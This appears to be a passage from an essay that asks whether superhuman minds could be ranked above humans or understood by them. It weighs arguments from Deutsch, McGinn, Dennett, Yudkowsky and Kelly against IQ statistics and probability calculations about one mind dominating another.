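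The second premise leaves out the limits on everyone's time and paper. A commenter in the online discussion objected that only a machine with infinite memory is truly universal, and that a limit on memory also limits which theories a mind can entertain. Another replied that people can make more memory whenever they need it. Deutsch concedes the basic point, and told Patel that he doesn't literally mean people can run any program, since finding the shortest route through a long enough list of cities would outlast the universe. But he regards limits of time and memory, which apply to every mind made of matter, as separate from limits on what a mind can compute in principle.

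These limits can still be very large in practice. Suppose someone tried to follow a thought in another brain by working through its operations on paper. At the rate Freitas assumed for neurons, a human brain processes 8.6 × 10¹³ bits per second. A person who handled one bit per second would need 2.7 million years to reproduce one second of that activity, and more than three billion years to reproduce a 20-minute thought. A greater mind might process far more per second than a human brain.

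Yudkowsky made the same objection in the 1996 message that introduced the Perceptual Transcend. He expected greater minds to think in semantic primitives that human brains could not comprehend and could simulate only through "billions of years of labor". He called Turing equivalence, which means that two machines can compute the same things given unlimited time and memory, "practically irrelevant" to such a case.

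Deutsch replies that people would not use pencils. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to think just as fast. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that machines must leave humanity behind forever, but it doesn't show that humans can match such a machine without that technology.

### What people manage to learn

If every person can understand whatever can be understood, it seems odd that so many people fail to learn things others find easy. Patel cited an adult literacy survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of Americans scored at the lowest level. He said people at this level could not find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could explain quantum computing.

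Deutsch answered that brain damage can put some tasks out of reach, but that a difficulty affecting a quarter of the population can't be due to faulty hardware. He said it must lie in software, by which he means the ideas, habits and wishes that people have acquired or were born with. His example was Brett Hall, who makes a podcast about his work. Hall would like to speak Mandarin, and nothing about his brain prevents him, but he will never want to enough to learn it. Some of Deutsch's relatives who had to migrate quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Deutsch argued that people who can't read a driving licence are in effect from a different culture, and would have to learn a whole way of thinking before they could learn quantum computing.

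Patel replied that the IQs of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8, roughly what one would get by testing the same person on two different days. He thought inherited differences in the brain explained this much better than culture did. Deutsch said that correlations are everywhere, and that the real cause might be something nobody had measured, such as how adults treat a child around age four. If adults unconsciously responded to some trait that twins share, the twins would end up alike.

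Patel's explanation is more plausible, since Deutsch's requires a hidden cause that works the same way in many different families. But even an inherited difference need not be a difference in kind. If one student needs a week to follow a proof and another needs a year, they differ in how fast they learn, which universality allows.

People's failures to learn something cannot refute universality, because Deutsch can always attribute them to a lack of motive or background. He told Patel that his broader view, that all interesting problems are soluble, is philosophical and that no experiment could disprove it. But whether he is right makes little difference to someone who would need 300 years of study to understand quantum computing.

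### Following a program without understanding it

Even if all thinking is computation, someone who carries out the computation behind a thought may not have the thought. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 with his "Chinese room" thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in reply to those that come in. His replies may be perfect, but he doesn't understand them.

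A commenter in the discussion of Deutsch's book gave a more everyday example. He wrote that in kindergarten he could have learned the basic operations of logic, and so could have performed any computation. But if somebody had led him through what group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, implies about semiconductors, he would have had no idea why he was doing any of it, and he could not have worked out the result again if he forgot it.

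Some of Searle's critics reply that the man is only part of a system, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. This reply doesn't help Deutsch, because if the understanding belongs to the child, the rules and the paper together, then the child doesn't understand, and neither would a person who spent three billion years copying out an alien's thought.

Deutsch makes a better argument when he proposes putting the missing machinery inside the person. He imagines someone born without the part of the brain that produces love. That part communicates with the rest of the brain through electrical and chemical signals, so a device that computed and sent the right signals would enable the person to love. A similar device could supply whatever an alien's brain has and a human's lacks. The commenter accepted that if someone gradually extended his brain this way, his future self might come to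 understand anything, but he doubted that his future self could explain it to his present self.

Deutsch told Patel that an ape could also acquire a fully human intellect if somebody made intricate changes to its neurons, and he guessed that its smaller memory would not prevent this. If being able to *become* a mind that understands something counted as being able to understand it, apes and people would rank equally. Deutsch nevertheless ranks apes below people because apes lack the program that creates explanations.

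Deutsch's case must therefore depend on this program and not on the fact that human brains are universal computers. He thinks that humans acquired the program in a single jump, and that any being that has it can explain anything that can be explained. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he presents this partly as a guess, granting that other levels of universality might exist and only tentatively assuming that they don't. In effect, his scale has two levels, one for beings that can create explanations and one for everything else.

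His reason is that if people still couldn't understand something even with all the speed and memory they needed, the world would not be explicable. He compares believing in a realm that only superhumans can explain to believing in Persephone, whose stays in the underworld explained winter to the ancient Greeks. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because something may have an ordinary natural explanation that some minds can grasp and others can't, just as humans can understand quantum theory and chimpanzees can't.

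Deutsch made a better argument when he spoke to Patel. He argued that anyone can say something may be beyond human understanding, so the claim deserves attention only if it comes with an explanation of why. He added that even if a law of physics contained a function that no computer could evaluate, physicists could write the function down and study its properties. This is a good point about physics, but it shows that understanding something is different from computing it, as the commenter with the kindergarten example also argued.

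### Minds closed to some truths

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the British philosopher Colin McGinn gives the kind of explanation that Deutsch asks for. He calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its procedures for forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property or theory. McGinn distinguishes relative closure, in which other kinds of mind could solve the problem, from absolute closure, in which no possible mind could. He thinks most closure is relative, as with elementary arithmetic, which humans can do and armadillos can't.

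McGinn drew on the linguist Noam Chomsky, who in *Reflections on Language* (1975) distinguished *problems*, which human minds can in principle solve, from *mysteries*, which systematically elude them.

In McGinn's view, minds are products of biology, like bodies, and have different strengths and blind spots. Monkeys may grasp things that rats can't, and humans may grasp things that monkeys can't, so it would be surprising if humans could grasp everything. Electrons are real even though monkeys have no concept of them, and something humans could never conceive of might be real too.

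The limits of rat and monkey minds are a good reason to think that human minds could have limits too, but they don't show that any particular thing is beyond human understanding. Deutsch could also say that the series from rat to monkey to human leaves out the jump to creating explanations. Someone who found that each of a hundred pocket calculators lacked some function might wrongly expect a programmable computer to lack one too.

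McGinn's own example is consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces experience, and argues that humans can't form a concept of this property. Introspection shows people their experiences but not how these depend on the brain. The senses present the brain as an object in space, and McGinn thinks no spatial property could make its link to experience intelligible. He also holds that people can't infer the property from what they observe, because such inferences yield only concepts of the same general sort. People arrived at the concept of a molecule, for example, by imagining very small objects.

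If McGinn is right, more intelligence would not help us explain consciousness. He writes that even descendants with much larger frontal lobes would be stumped as long as they formed their empirical concepts in the same ways we do. He suspects that the answer is rather simple, since consciousness seems to have evolved long before language, in which case the problem would be hard because of the kind of problem it is rather than its complexity.

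McGinn's account of how people form concepts seems too narrow. Physicists use concepts such as the quantum state of a particle, which is nothing like a very small visible object. McGinn himself allows that mathematical concepts seem to come from neither the senses nor introspection, and he suggests that a mind which formed all its concepts this way might find the mind-body problem easy. Since humans already form some concepts this way, it isn't clear why they could never form the one needed to solve the problem. John Locke made a similar prediction in the 17th century, that the true science of matter would always be beyond human minds, and McGinn concedes that Locke now seems to have been wrong.

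Cognitive closure would not necessarily mean that minds can be ranked in levels. Chomsky suggested that the faculties which make people good at some mental tasks may make them poor at others, and McGinn wonders whether being good at understanding matter leaves humans unable to understand mind. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, published in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Jerry Fodor summed up McGinn's position by writing that people either aren't smart enough for the problem or are "smart in the wrong way". Fodor added that the two may come to the same thing, but the difference matters when ranking minds. A mind that was smart in the right way for consciousness might be hopeless at physics, which would make it incomparable with a human mind rather than above it.

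### Language, writing and instruments

In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of McGinn's book on consciousness, Dennett (1991) agreed that some things might in principle always be beyond human understanding, but objected that McGinn had considered only the "naked" brain. People are born with brains that probably can't grasp long division without pencil and paper, let alone calculus, but they have learned to do much of the work outside their heads. Dennett considered language the greatest of these aids. He pointed out that Chomsky and Fodor both held that people can understand an unlimited number of sentences, and asked why these should not include the sentences that state the solution to a supposed mystery.

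This inference from sentences to ideas is too quick, because people can parse a sentence without understanding it. An English speaker who knows no algebra can see how the words fit together in "Every finite integral domain is a field" but won't know what it means. If humans cannot grasp a concept, they will also be unable to learn what the word for it means.

Dennett's remark about monkeys is more persuasive. A monkey doesn't understand the answers to questions about electrons, but it doesn't understand the questions either, so it "isn't baffled, not even a little bit". Dennett argued that McGinn's case needs an example of a creature that definitely understands a question and definitely can't understand the answer. McGinn's paper gives the examples of children, who may be in this position for a while but grow out of it, and an imaginary mind whose ideas are all copies of what it has sensed.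 Such a mind might wonder why the pressure of a gas rises with its temperature, but could never conceive of molecules.

Dennett is right that there is no clear real-life example. But his test can detect closure only where a creature understands the question. If there are matters that humans can't even ask about, humans would be no more baffled by them than the monkey is.

Instruments extend human concepts by turning what people can't sense into a form they can sense. Nobody can see infrared light or hear most bat calls, but a camera can turn infrared light into a visible picture, and a recorder can slow the calls down until people can hear them. Such instruments give people facts they would otherwise lack, but they don't increase the number of facts a person can combine in a single thought.

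### Four variables at once

The Australian psychologist Graeme Halford, with Baker, McCredden and colleagues, tried to measure that number in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They asked people to interpret statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. Suppose that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones by 2 points if the cakes are chocolate and by 5 if they are carrot. Freshness and flavour then have a two-way interaction. If the preference for fresh cakes rises by 3 points from chocolate to carrot when the cakes are plain, but by 7 when they are iced, the interaction is three-way, and nobody can describe it correctly without considering all three variables.

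The researchers chose such problems because interactions are hard to break up into groups, which is how people normally get round their limits. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news report on the experiment, gives the example of a baker who treats "cream butter, sugar and egg together" as one step. The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who were used to reading such data. Each problem showed a bar graph of invented results on an everyday topic, and participants had to complete a sentence so that it described the graph correctly. To separate complexity from the amount of information, the researchers compared one three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems that had the same total number of bars.

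Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and they did no better than chance on five-way interactions. They also became less confident, and afterwards said things like "I kept losing information". Halford and his colleagues concluded that people can process at most about four variables at once.

A test of thirty people on one type of problem is a narrow basis for claiming a limit on human thought, but research on memory points to a similar number. *The Magical Mystery Four*, a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, estimates that young adults can hold three to five meaningful items in their central memory store.

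In a news release from the University of Queensland (1998), Halford said that overloaded operators typically have all the knowledge and skills for a task but have to integrate too much information in a single decision. The University of Queensland (2005) warned when announcing the later experiment that such workers may fall back on a simplified version of the task and make the wrong decision.

Written notes remove the limit if the aim is only to get the right answer. A graph of five variables with two values each has 32 bars. Someone can find the five-way interaction by subtracting the bars in pairs, then subtracting the 16 results in pairs, and continuing until one number is left. This takes 31 subtractions, each involving only two numbers. A schoolchild could therefore use pencil and paper to solve a problem on which experienced academics could only guess.

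But a child who followed this procedure would get a number with little understanding of how the five variables work together. The academics could already see the graph, so remembering the data can't have been their only difficulty. They also had to see how the parts were related. A child can do the subtractions without seeing this, because no step brings all the parts together.

*Familiarity acts as a reduction in objective complexity*, a study of visual memory, concluded that complexity depends on what a person already knows as well as on the number of visual elements. The limit of about four therefore seems to apply to units, which practice can make larger, as it does for chess masters. Somebody who studied five-way interactions for years might come to recognize common patterns among them at a glance. A mind that could hold 40 units would differ from a human one only in capacity, but it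 would see directly how 40 unfamiliar things were related, whereas people could only calculate it.

### Never, not in a lifetime and not at once

Saying that humans "cannot grasp" something can mean that they could never grasp it, whatever time, teaching and notes they had. McGinn claims this about consciousness, and Deutsch denies that it is true of anything. Neither has proved his case, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since a person who has failed to understand something so far may still succeed later.

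An idea may be beyond humans because nobody could grasp it in a lifetime. In 2016, for example, the computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to produce a mathematical proof that took up about 200 terabytes. A person could check any line of it, but someone who read 20 characters a second would need more than 300,000 years to finish. This kind of limit depends on how fast people think and how long they live, so a faster or longer-lived mind could overcome it without thinking in any new way.

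The claim that humans cannot think something may also mean that they can work through it in pieces but cannot grasp it all at once. The five-way interactions are an example, and thinking faster would not let people grasp them that way.

A scale of levels like the one based on the Perceptual Transcend needs only this last kind of limit. Deutsch could accept such a difference between minds, since the lower mind can eventually reach the same understanding. But the difference would have to hold across a wide range of subjects, because seeing more variables in a bar graph would only make a mind better at reading bar graphs.

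Fictional barriers such as Lem's zones of silence require that the lower mind be unable to reason its way across, though not necessarily forever. If understanding the next level would take a human a million years, humans would be stuck below it until somebody changed their brains, which is also how minds cross the barriers in the stories. A truth that humans could never grasp would be a less reliable basis for ranking minds, because the minds that could grasp it might be unable to understand something that humans can.

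## Comparing superhuman minds with ants, apes and geniuses

People who expect superhuman minds to be beyond human understanding seldom offer an account like McGinn's of how humans form concepts. More often they offer a comparison, usually with ants. Set out as an argument, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A superhuman mind would stand to people as people stand to ants.
2. Ants can't understand people.
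3. Therefore people couldn't understand a superhuman mind.

Some writers use apes or goldfish instead. The conclusion follows only if whatever stops the animal from understanding people would also stop people from understanding a superhuman mind. If ants can't understand people because people are so far above them, then people might well be unable to understand a mind equally far above their own. But ants don't understand beetles or even other ants, whose minds are as close to their own as any could be, so their failure seems to have less to do with the size of the gap than with what ants are like.

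The first premise also compares the sizes of two gaps, which requires an interval scale, and nobody has one that covers ants, people and superhuman minds.

### What insects get right about people

Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) discussed the comparison on a mailing list for futurists, during a debate about Vinge's predictions. Hal Finney, a computer programmer, found it attractive but too simple. He wrote that insects probably have no understanding in the human sense and may be more like nature's robots. An ability that insects lack can't break down when they meet something as complicated as a person, so the analogy needs an ability that they do have and that fails when they deal with people.

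The closest equivalent Finney could find was a model of the world. A butterfly finds flowers, avoids predators and rests when it needs to. Even if it does this without awareness, its built-in behaviour amounts to a rough model of its surroundings, which include people. Finney thought that, at the insect's own level of detail, this model works as well for people as for everything else. Butterflies flee from large animals, and some of the people who approach them do want to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have long thrived alongside humanity. They can't predict complex human events such as elections, but they respond roughly correctly to the few things about people that affect them.

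Finney concluded that people might similarly predict some simple things about a greater mind's behavior, although they couldn't understand most of its mental life. He thought Hanson's reasoning from general principles of selection and evolution might be an example. People can expect such a mind to need energy without understanding its thoughts. They can also expect that if many such minds compete, those that copy themselves most will become common.

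However, Finney chose mostly insects that do well, and the butterfly's rule works on people only because it works on anything large. Insects' rules often fail when people do something no other animal does. Moths circle electric lamps, and ants carry poisoned bait back to the nest because it tastes like food. The bait's makers know enough about ants to exploit the rules ants follow. Being able to partly predict a greater mind is therefore better protection if that mind is indifferent than if it is hostile.

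Insects also acquired their rules through an enormous number of deaths. After manufacturers put glucose in cockroach bait, some cockroach populations evolved a distaste for glucose because the cockroaches that liked it died. People meeting a superhuman mind for the first time would have no such history and would have to rely on reasoning.

### A chimpanzee or a goldfish

Vinge also took part in the debate among Finney and colleagues, where Michael Lorrey had argued that the limit of what people can foresee is like a horizon that recedes as they advance. Vinge agreed that someone who became more than human would see it that way. But he thought the change would very likely be comparable to the difference between a human and a chimpanzee or, he added with a smiley, a goldfish. The human mind has been flexible enough to cope with earlier technologies, but he expected this change to be greater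 in kind.

Vinge was right that people's past success in adapting to new technology is weak evidence that they could adapt to superhuman minds. The steam engine and the telephone changed how people lived, but neither was more intelligent than its users. That doesn't tell us how large the gap between people and a superhuman mind would be, and Vinge's comparisons with chimpanzees and goldfish suggest very different sizes. A chimpanzee in a zoo can learn which keeper brings the food and when a neighbour is about to attack, and in some experiments apes do as well as small children. A goldfish can do much less. If the gap were like the one between chimpanzees and people, people might recognize many of the superhuman mind's aims and habits. A few days earlier, Vinge had written more cautiously that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of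 the past".

### What people have and ants lack

People have language, which lets them describe things they have never met, including minds unlike their own. Nobody can explain a mortgage to an ant, but a greater mind could try to explain itself to people, as Golem does, though it might fail, lie or choose not to try.

People can also pool what they learn through science. Damien Sullivan remarked in the 1998 debate that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747, yet companies build them. Ants divide their labour too, but they don't record explanations for later ants to correct. A research community might slowly build up an account of a superhuman mind, even if each member understood only a small part of it.

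Finally, people can know that they don't understand something. Dennett's monkey is not baffled by electrons, and an ant walking across a chessboard doesn't suspect that it is missing anything. The engineers in Lem's story at least know that they can't explain Honest Annie. People in their position could investigate further and be careful in the meantime.

A defender of the analogy could reply that a greater mind might have an ability that people lack as completely as ants lack language. That lack would be a form of McGinn's cognitive closure. The limits of ants, like those of his rats and monkeys, show only that such closure is possible in people.

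The result also depends on the choice of lesser mind, and the comparison itself gives no reason to choose an ant over a child. Adults are far more capable than six-year-olds, but a six-year-old understands a good deal of what adults do and can ask about the rest. If a superhuman mind were to adults as adults are to six-year-olds, adults could partly understand it.

### The ladder beneath the analogy

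Ranking ants, apes, people and superhuman minds extends an old idea, the *scala naturae* or ladder of nature, which orders living things from lowest to highest. Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, traces it in Western thought to Aristotle. Medieval versions placed angels, like those Aquinas described, above humans. The idea also appeared in China, where, according to *Before Linnaeus and Darwin* (2026), the 16th-century naturalist Li Shizhen arranged animals from insects through fish, reptiles, birds and beasts to humans, an order he described as "from humble to noble".

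Charles Darwin's theory of evolution replaced the ladder with a branching tree, but psychologists who studied animals were slow to give up the ladder. Marino (2024) quotes the influential psychologist Harry Harlow, who wrote in 1958 that animals' success on learning problems would roughly match their positions on "the phylogenetic scale". A 1964 textbook described climbing the scale from fish to primates.

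William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell attacked this way of thinking in 1969. As Macphail summarizes their argument, living species are at the tips of the evolutionary tree's branches, and no tip is higher or lower than another. Goldfish and rats share an ancestor that lived more than 400 million years ago, and both lines have been evolving for the same length of time since, so goldfish are not an early stage of rats. Likewise, chimpanzees are not an early stage of humans.

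One of Hodos and Campbell's main targets was M. E. Bitterman, who had compared goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys. In one of his tasks, an animal learned which of two choices earned a reward, and then the experimenter repeatedly switched the reward between them. Rats got better at adjusting, while goldfish apparently didn't. Bitterman classed performances as "ratlike" or "fishlike". Turtles were ratlike when the choices differed in position but fishlike when they differed in appearance, and he described this pattern as what happens "as we ascend the phyletic scale". He later retracted the claim that goldfish never improve. Hodos and Campbell's objection applies whether or not that claim is true, because living animals that don't descend from one another can't show the stages by which intelligence evolved.

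This objection rules out the idea that evolution itself ranks species. People can still compare species on an ability they choose. Saying that cheetahs run faster than tortoises, for example, doesn't imply that cheetahs descend from tortoises. Macphail accepted the criticism but thought it would be reasonable to call one species more intelligent than another if it could solve a wider range of problems. But the species with the wider range dominates only if it can also solve everything the other can.

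Greenberg (1995), in *Anagenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology*, defended grades, which are levels of ability that species can share whatever their ancestry. In 1968 Ethel Tobach and T. C. Schneirla had proposed five levels based on how flexibly animals behave, with all primates at the top. Greenberg thought this ignored the variety among primates, so he split the top level into primates without language, apes that use language, and humans. Other researchers dispute that any ape has learned a language.

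Greenberg acknowledged that the criteria for grades are subjective, and rankings depend heavily on them. One of his own examples grades ants by how well they build nests. Applied to all animals, that criterion might put weaver ants, which sew leaves together with silk, above chimpanzees, which bend branches into a bed for the night.

Macphail argued that experiments had not demonstrated any difference in intellect among vertebrates other than humans, and that psychologists should assume there was none until someone demonstrated one. He attributed human superiority to an inborn capacity for acquiring language. If he was right, it makes no difference whether Vinge meant the chimpanzee or the goldfish, because the two are equal in intellect and both rank below humans. But a failure to demonstrate a difference is weak evidence that none exists, particularly when a fish may do badly on a test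 because it can't see the cues well or isn't hungry. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025), which is critical of the field's assumptions, reports that the dominant view now is that general intelligence varies by degree across species.

Some abilities may still have to appear in a fixed order. Dennett proposed a tower of four floors. Creatures on the lowest floor have only the behaviour they were born with, and those on the second learn by trial and error. Those on the third try out options in their heads before acting. Those on the top floor use language and other social tools to benefit from others' discoveries. The psychologists Russell Gray and Alex Taylor discussed a taller version in 2015 but worried that any tower is too much like the *scala naturae*. In *Towers and Trees*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) considers this concern reasonable but replies that evolution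 can include processes in which one step must come before another.

This is a better basis for levels than a row of living animals because it gives a reason why one level comes after another. But it doesn't help much with superhuman minds, because even if each of Dennett's four floors rests on the one below, we can't infer from that whether there is a fifth.

### The village idiot and Einstein

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that picturing a superhuman mind as about as far above Einstein as Einstein is above everyone else greatly exaggerates the differences between people. In his view, people picture a scale that runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein because they deal socially only with other people. He drew a longer scale, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end. He put planet-sized brains and fictional beings such as Vinge's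 Old One and the Blight far to the right.

Yudkowsky measures the distance between minds by how much their brain designs differ. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and at most a few minor genetic differences separate them. He says that either man is vastly further from a chimpanzee, and that a chimpanzee couldn't tell which one was Einstein.

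Difference in design is a poor measure of capability, partly because it doesn't show which of two minds is more capable. An octopus's brain is less like a human brain than a mouse's is, but that doesn't make the octopus less capable than the mouse. Small differences in design can also have large effects, as when one loose wire silences a radio. And the chimpanzee's inability to tell the two men apart doesn't show that the difference between them is small. Someone who can't read Chinese may likewise be unable to tell a great Chinese poem from a shopping list, though the two are very different.

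The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was astonished and attributed the disagreement to culture, since he had read about planet-sized brains when he was twelve. But two people could agree on all the facts and still draw different diagrams. The invented figures below show how many problems each mind can solve.

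| | Problems solved | Base-10 logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 10 | 1 |
| Chimpanzee | 100 | 2 |
| Village idiot | 100,000 | 5 |
| Einstein | 1,000,000 | 6 |

Hofstadter's picture matches a diagram of the number of problems solved, on which Einstein is nine times as far from the village idiot as the village idiot is from the chimpanzee. Yudkowsky's matches a diagram of the logarithms of those numbers, on which the village idiot is three units from the chimpanzee and one from Einstein. Both diagrams keep the four in the same order. Choosing between them would require explaining why equal distances on one of them represent equal differences in intelligence, and neither man did so in the exchange Yudkowsky reports.

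The diagram is more useful as a warning against treating Einstein as the upper limit. Yudkowsky points out that human brains evolved for things like hunting deer and arguing over who gets the meat, and that people struggle to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. It would be a remarkable coincidence if a brain that evolved this way were close to the best possible one for physics. This is a good reason to think that a mind could be more capable than Einstein's, but it doesn't let us estimate how much more. Yudkowsky admits that he is generalizing from fictional evidence when he fills the right-hand side of his scale with beings from science fiction.

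### Why IQ stops working

An IQ score shows how a person ranks among other people, so it isn't the number that such a diagram needs, even though Lem's Golem uses it for its inflated brain and a machine with an IQ of 1,000 is easy to imagine. The publisher of a test first gives it to a large sample of people, then converts each result into a position on a normal curve (a bell curve) with an average of 100 and usually a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15.

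| IQ | Standard deviations above average | People who score at least this high |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 741 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 200 | 6.67 | 1 in 76 billion |
| 1,000 | 60 | 1 in 10⁷⁸⁴ |

Probably none of the roughly eight billion people alive has an IQ of 200 in this sense. An IQ of 1,000 would rank someone as the cleverest of about 10⁷⁰⁰ times as many people as there are atoms in the observable universe, but we could not infer from the score what that person could do.

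The scores become unreliable long before that. In a sample of 2,200 people, the best result is one in 2,200, which corresponds to an IQ of about 150. Giving anyone a higher score means assuming that the normal curve keeps its shape further out, which a sample of that size can't confirm.

IQ is a rank, so it can stay the same while ability changes. If everyone became much better at reasoning overnight, the average IQ would still be 100 once publishers recalibrated the tests on a new sample. Something like this happened in the 20th century, when each generation in many countries did better on the tests than the last and publishers kept resetting the average.

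Psychologists originally calculated IQ by dividing a child's "mental age" by the child's actual age and multiplying by 100. A five-year-old who did as well as a typical ten-year-old had an IQ of 200, which is how some children got scores that would be nearly impossible today. This older formula doesn't help with superhuman minds either, because a five-year-old with an IQ of 1,000 would only perform like a typical fifty-year-old.

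One could define a "height quotient" in the same way. If men average 175 cm with a standard deviation of 7 cm, a five-metre giraffe has a height quotient of nearly 800. That figure is odd but meaningful, because anyone can convert it back into centimetres, and a tape measure works on giraffes as well as on men. IQ has no underlying unit like the centimetre, and IQ tests have a maximum score. Two machines that answered every question correctly would both get that score, even if one were far more capable than the other.

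Item response theory, a method used by test designers, comes closer to measuring ability the way we measure length. It places people and questions on the same scale, so that in its simplest version a person has an even chance of correctly answering a question at their own level. In principle, the scale could extend past the best human, with questions that only greater minds can answer. But human results can't show where those questions belong on the scale, because any two questions that every human fails look equally hard. Placing them would require results from minds that could answer some of them. Even then, a single scale would work only if the order of difficulty were largely the same for those minds as for humans.

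## Whether intelligence has too many dimensions to rank

Kevin Kelly thinks that a single scale for all minds is impossible, however carefully anyone designs the tests. He made his case in the online magazine Backchannel in April 2017, in an essay that also appears on his blog, The Technium, as *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He argues that intelligence consists of many different abilities that have no common measure. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, and that expecting minds far above our own is closer to a religious belief than a scientific one.

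### Kelly's space of minds

Kelly compares a mind to a symphony, which can differ from another in melody, pitch and tempo as well as in volume. He says people who expect superhuman minds treat intelligence as if it were volume alone, so that a small animal is quiet, a genius is loud, and a much louder mind seems possible. In his view, each kind of thinking, such as deduction or long-term memory, is its own continuum. Together these form a space of possible minds, in which some are elaborate mixtures and others are simple but extreme. Kelly places the human mind in a corner of this space, because it evolved to keep one species alive on one planet.

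Kelly challenges people who believe in a ladder of intelligence to rank eight animals from lowest to highest, including a parrot, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla. He says no scientific evidence supports any such ranking. Nor does anyone have a measure that shows the eight to be equal, and zoologists find remarkable differences in how animals think. He says a squirrel can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years, far beyond what people can do, though it is dim in other ways. Calculators outdo people at arithmetic. Kelly expects engineers to invent kinds of thinking that have no counterpart in nature, just as they learned to fly with propellers and fixed wings instead of flapping ones. He would call the resulting minds alien rather than superior.

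These examples make it likely that many pairs of minds are incomparable. They don't show that every pair is, and Kelly's essay itself suggests otherwise. It lists 26 kinds of mind that might exist, including a slow one with a vast memory and a supremely logical one without emotion. The first is a mind like a human's that answers faster. It would do everything at least as well as a person, and better whenever there was a deadline, so it would dominate the person. Four others differ in whether they can imagine or create a "greater mind", a phrase that should be as meaningless as "smarter than humans" if Kelly is right.

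At the end of the essay, Kelly concedes that he may be wrong, that somebody might discover a universal measure of intelligence, and that superhuman AI is very unlikely but has a probability above zero. A meaningless claim can't be unlikely, because it doesn't describe anything that could happen or fail to happen. So his considered view seems to be that superhuman minds are improbable, which is easier to defend than the view that the idea is meaningless.

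### Better at everything

Ranking minds can be meaningful even without a common measure for their abilities. Without one, there is no unique way to add up a mind's abilities into one number. But a mind that is better than another at every ability ranks higher however those abilities are weighted.

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), argues that his conclusion would be wrong even if machine intelligence were always a bundle of separate capabilities, which it leaves as an open question. Playing centre field in baseball, for example, takes several skills, including running, throwing, telling balls from strikes and hitting with power. Every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at it than the writer, because each is far ahead in every skill. The writer expects machines to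 overtake people gradually, in more and more dimensions, with no single moment at which they become smarter.

One reader commented that people know the component skills of centre field, and asked whether anyone knows those of intelligence as well. The rules of baseball determine much of what a fielder needs to do, while no such rules exist for minds. The example also compares an amateur with professionals. Two major-league players are much harder to rank, since one may hit harder while the other throws better.

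Kelly also argues against dominance, predicting that "no one entity will do all we do better", because engineers always face trade-offs and a mind that does everything will do nothing as well as a specialist. But a mind can dominate humans without beating specialized machines, since it only has to match or beat humans at every ability. Kelly could answer that humans are also specialists, in their own part of the space of possible minds. Even then, trade-offs mainly limit designs that have the same resources. A racing bicycle gives up strength for speed, but a lorry is both faster and stronger than a handcart. Kelly also suggests that every ability has a limit, and that humans may already be near some of these limits. That would not prevent dominance either, because a mind could match humans wherever they had reached the limit and beat them elsewhere.

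### How often one mind would dominate

His objection is more powerful as a claim about how rare dominance would be. Suppose two minds differ at random on ten unrelated abilities, with no ties, so that each is equally likely to be better at any one of them. The chance that the first mind wins all ten is the chance of tossing ten heads in a row, or 1 in 1,024. The second mind might win them all instead, so the chance that one of the two dominates is 1 in 512. In general, for *n* abilities, it is

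2 × (½)ⁿ = 2¹⁻ⁿ

In *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021), Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues derive this formula for any kind of choice that people judge on several criteria. They also generated artificial problems with 1,024 options, each made up of ten yes-or-no decisions. The share of options that no other option dominated was under 5 per cent with two criteria, about half with seven, and more than 99 per cent with 20, so ranking the options by dominance on 20 criteria would put almost all of them at the top.

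Dominance becomes more common if abilities tend to go together. Suppose that one mind's lead over another on each ability is the sum of two random parts, one shared by all the abilities and one specific to that ability, and that all the parts are independent and follow the same bell curve, centred on zero. The first mind leads on all *n* abilities only if the shared part favours it by more than any of the specific parts counts against it. The shared part must therefore be the largest of *n* + 1 independent random numbers from the same curve, which has a chance of 1 in *n* + 1. Either mind could be the one that leads, so the chance of dominance is 2 in *n* + 1.

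| Number of abilities | Chance of dominance, unrelated abilities | Chance of dominance, half of the variation shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2 | 2 in 3 |
| 3 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 1 in 512 | 2 in 11 |
| 20 | 1 in 524,288 | 2 in 21 |

If 100 minds took ten unrelated tests, dominance, which requires one mind to outscore the other on every test, would rank on average fewer than ten of the 4,950 pairs. If half of the variation in scores were shared across the tests, it would rank about 900. The number of pairs that can be ranked therefore depends heavily on how strongly real abilities correlate, which has to be measured.

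### How finely to divide abilities

Both columns of the table describe minds that are evenly matched overall. Dominance is much more likely when one mind is far ahead, but it still becomes unlikely if the list of abilities is long enough. A mind with an independent 99 per cent chance of winning on each ability wins on all of 10 abilities about 90 per cent of the time, on all of 100 about 37 per cent of the time, and on all of 1,000 about once in 23,000 comparisons.

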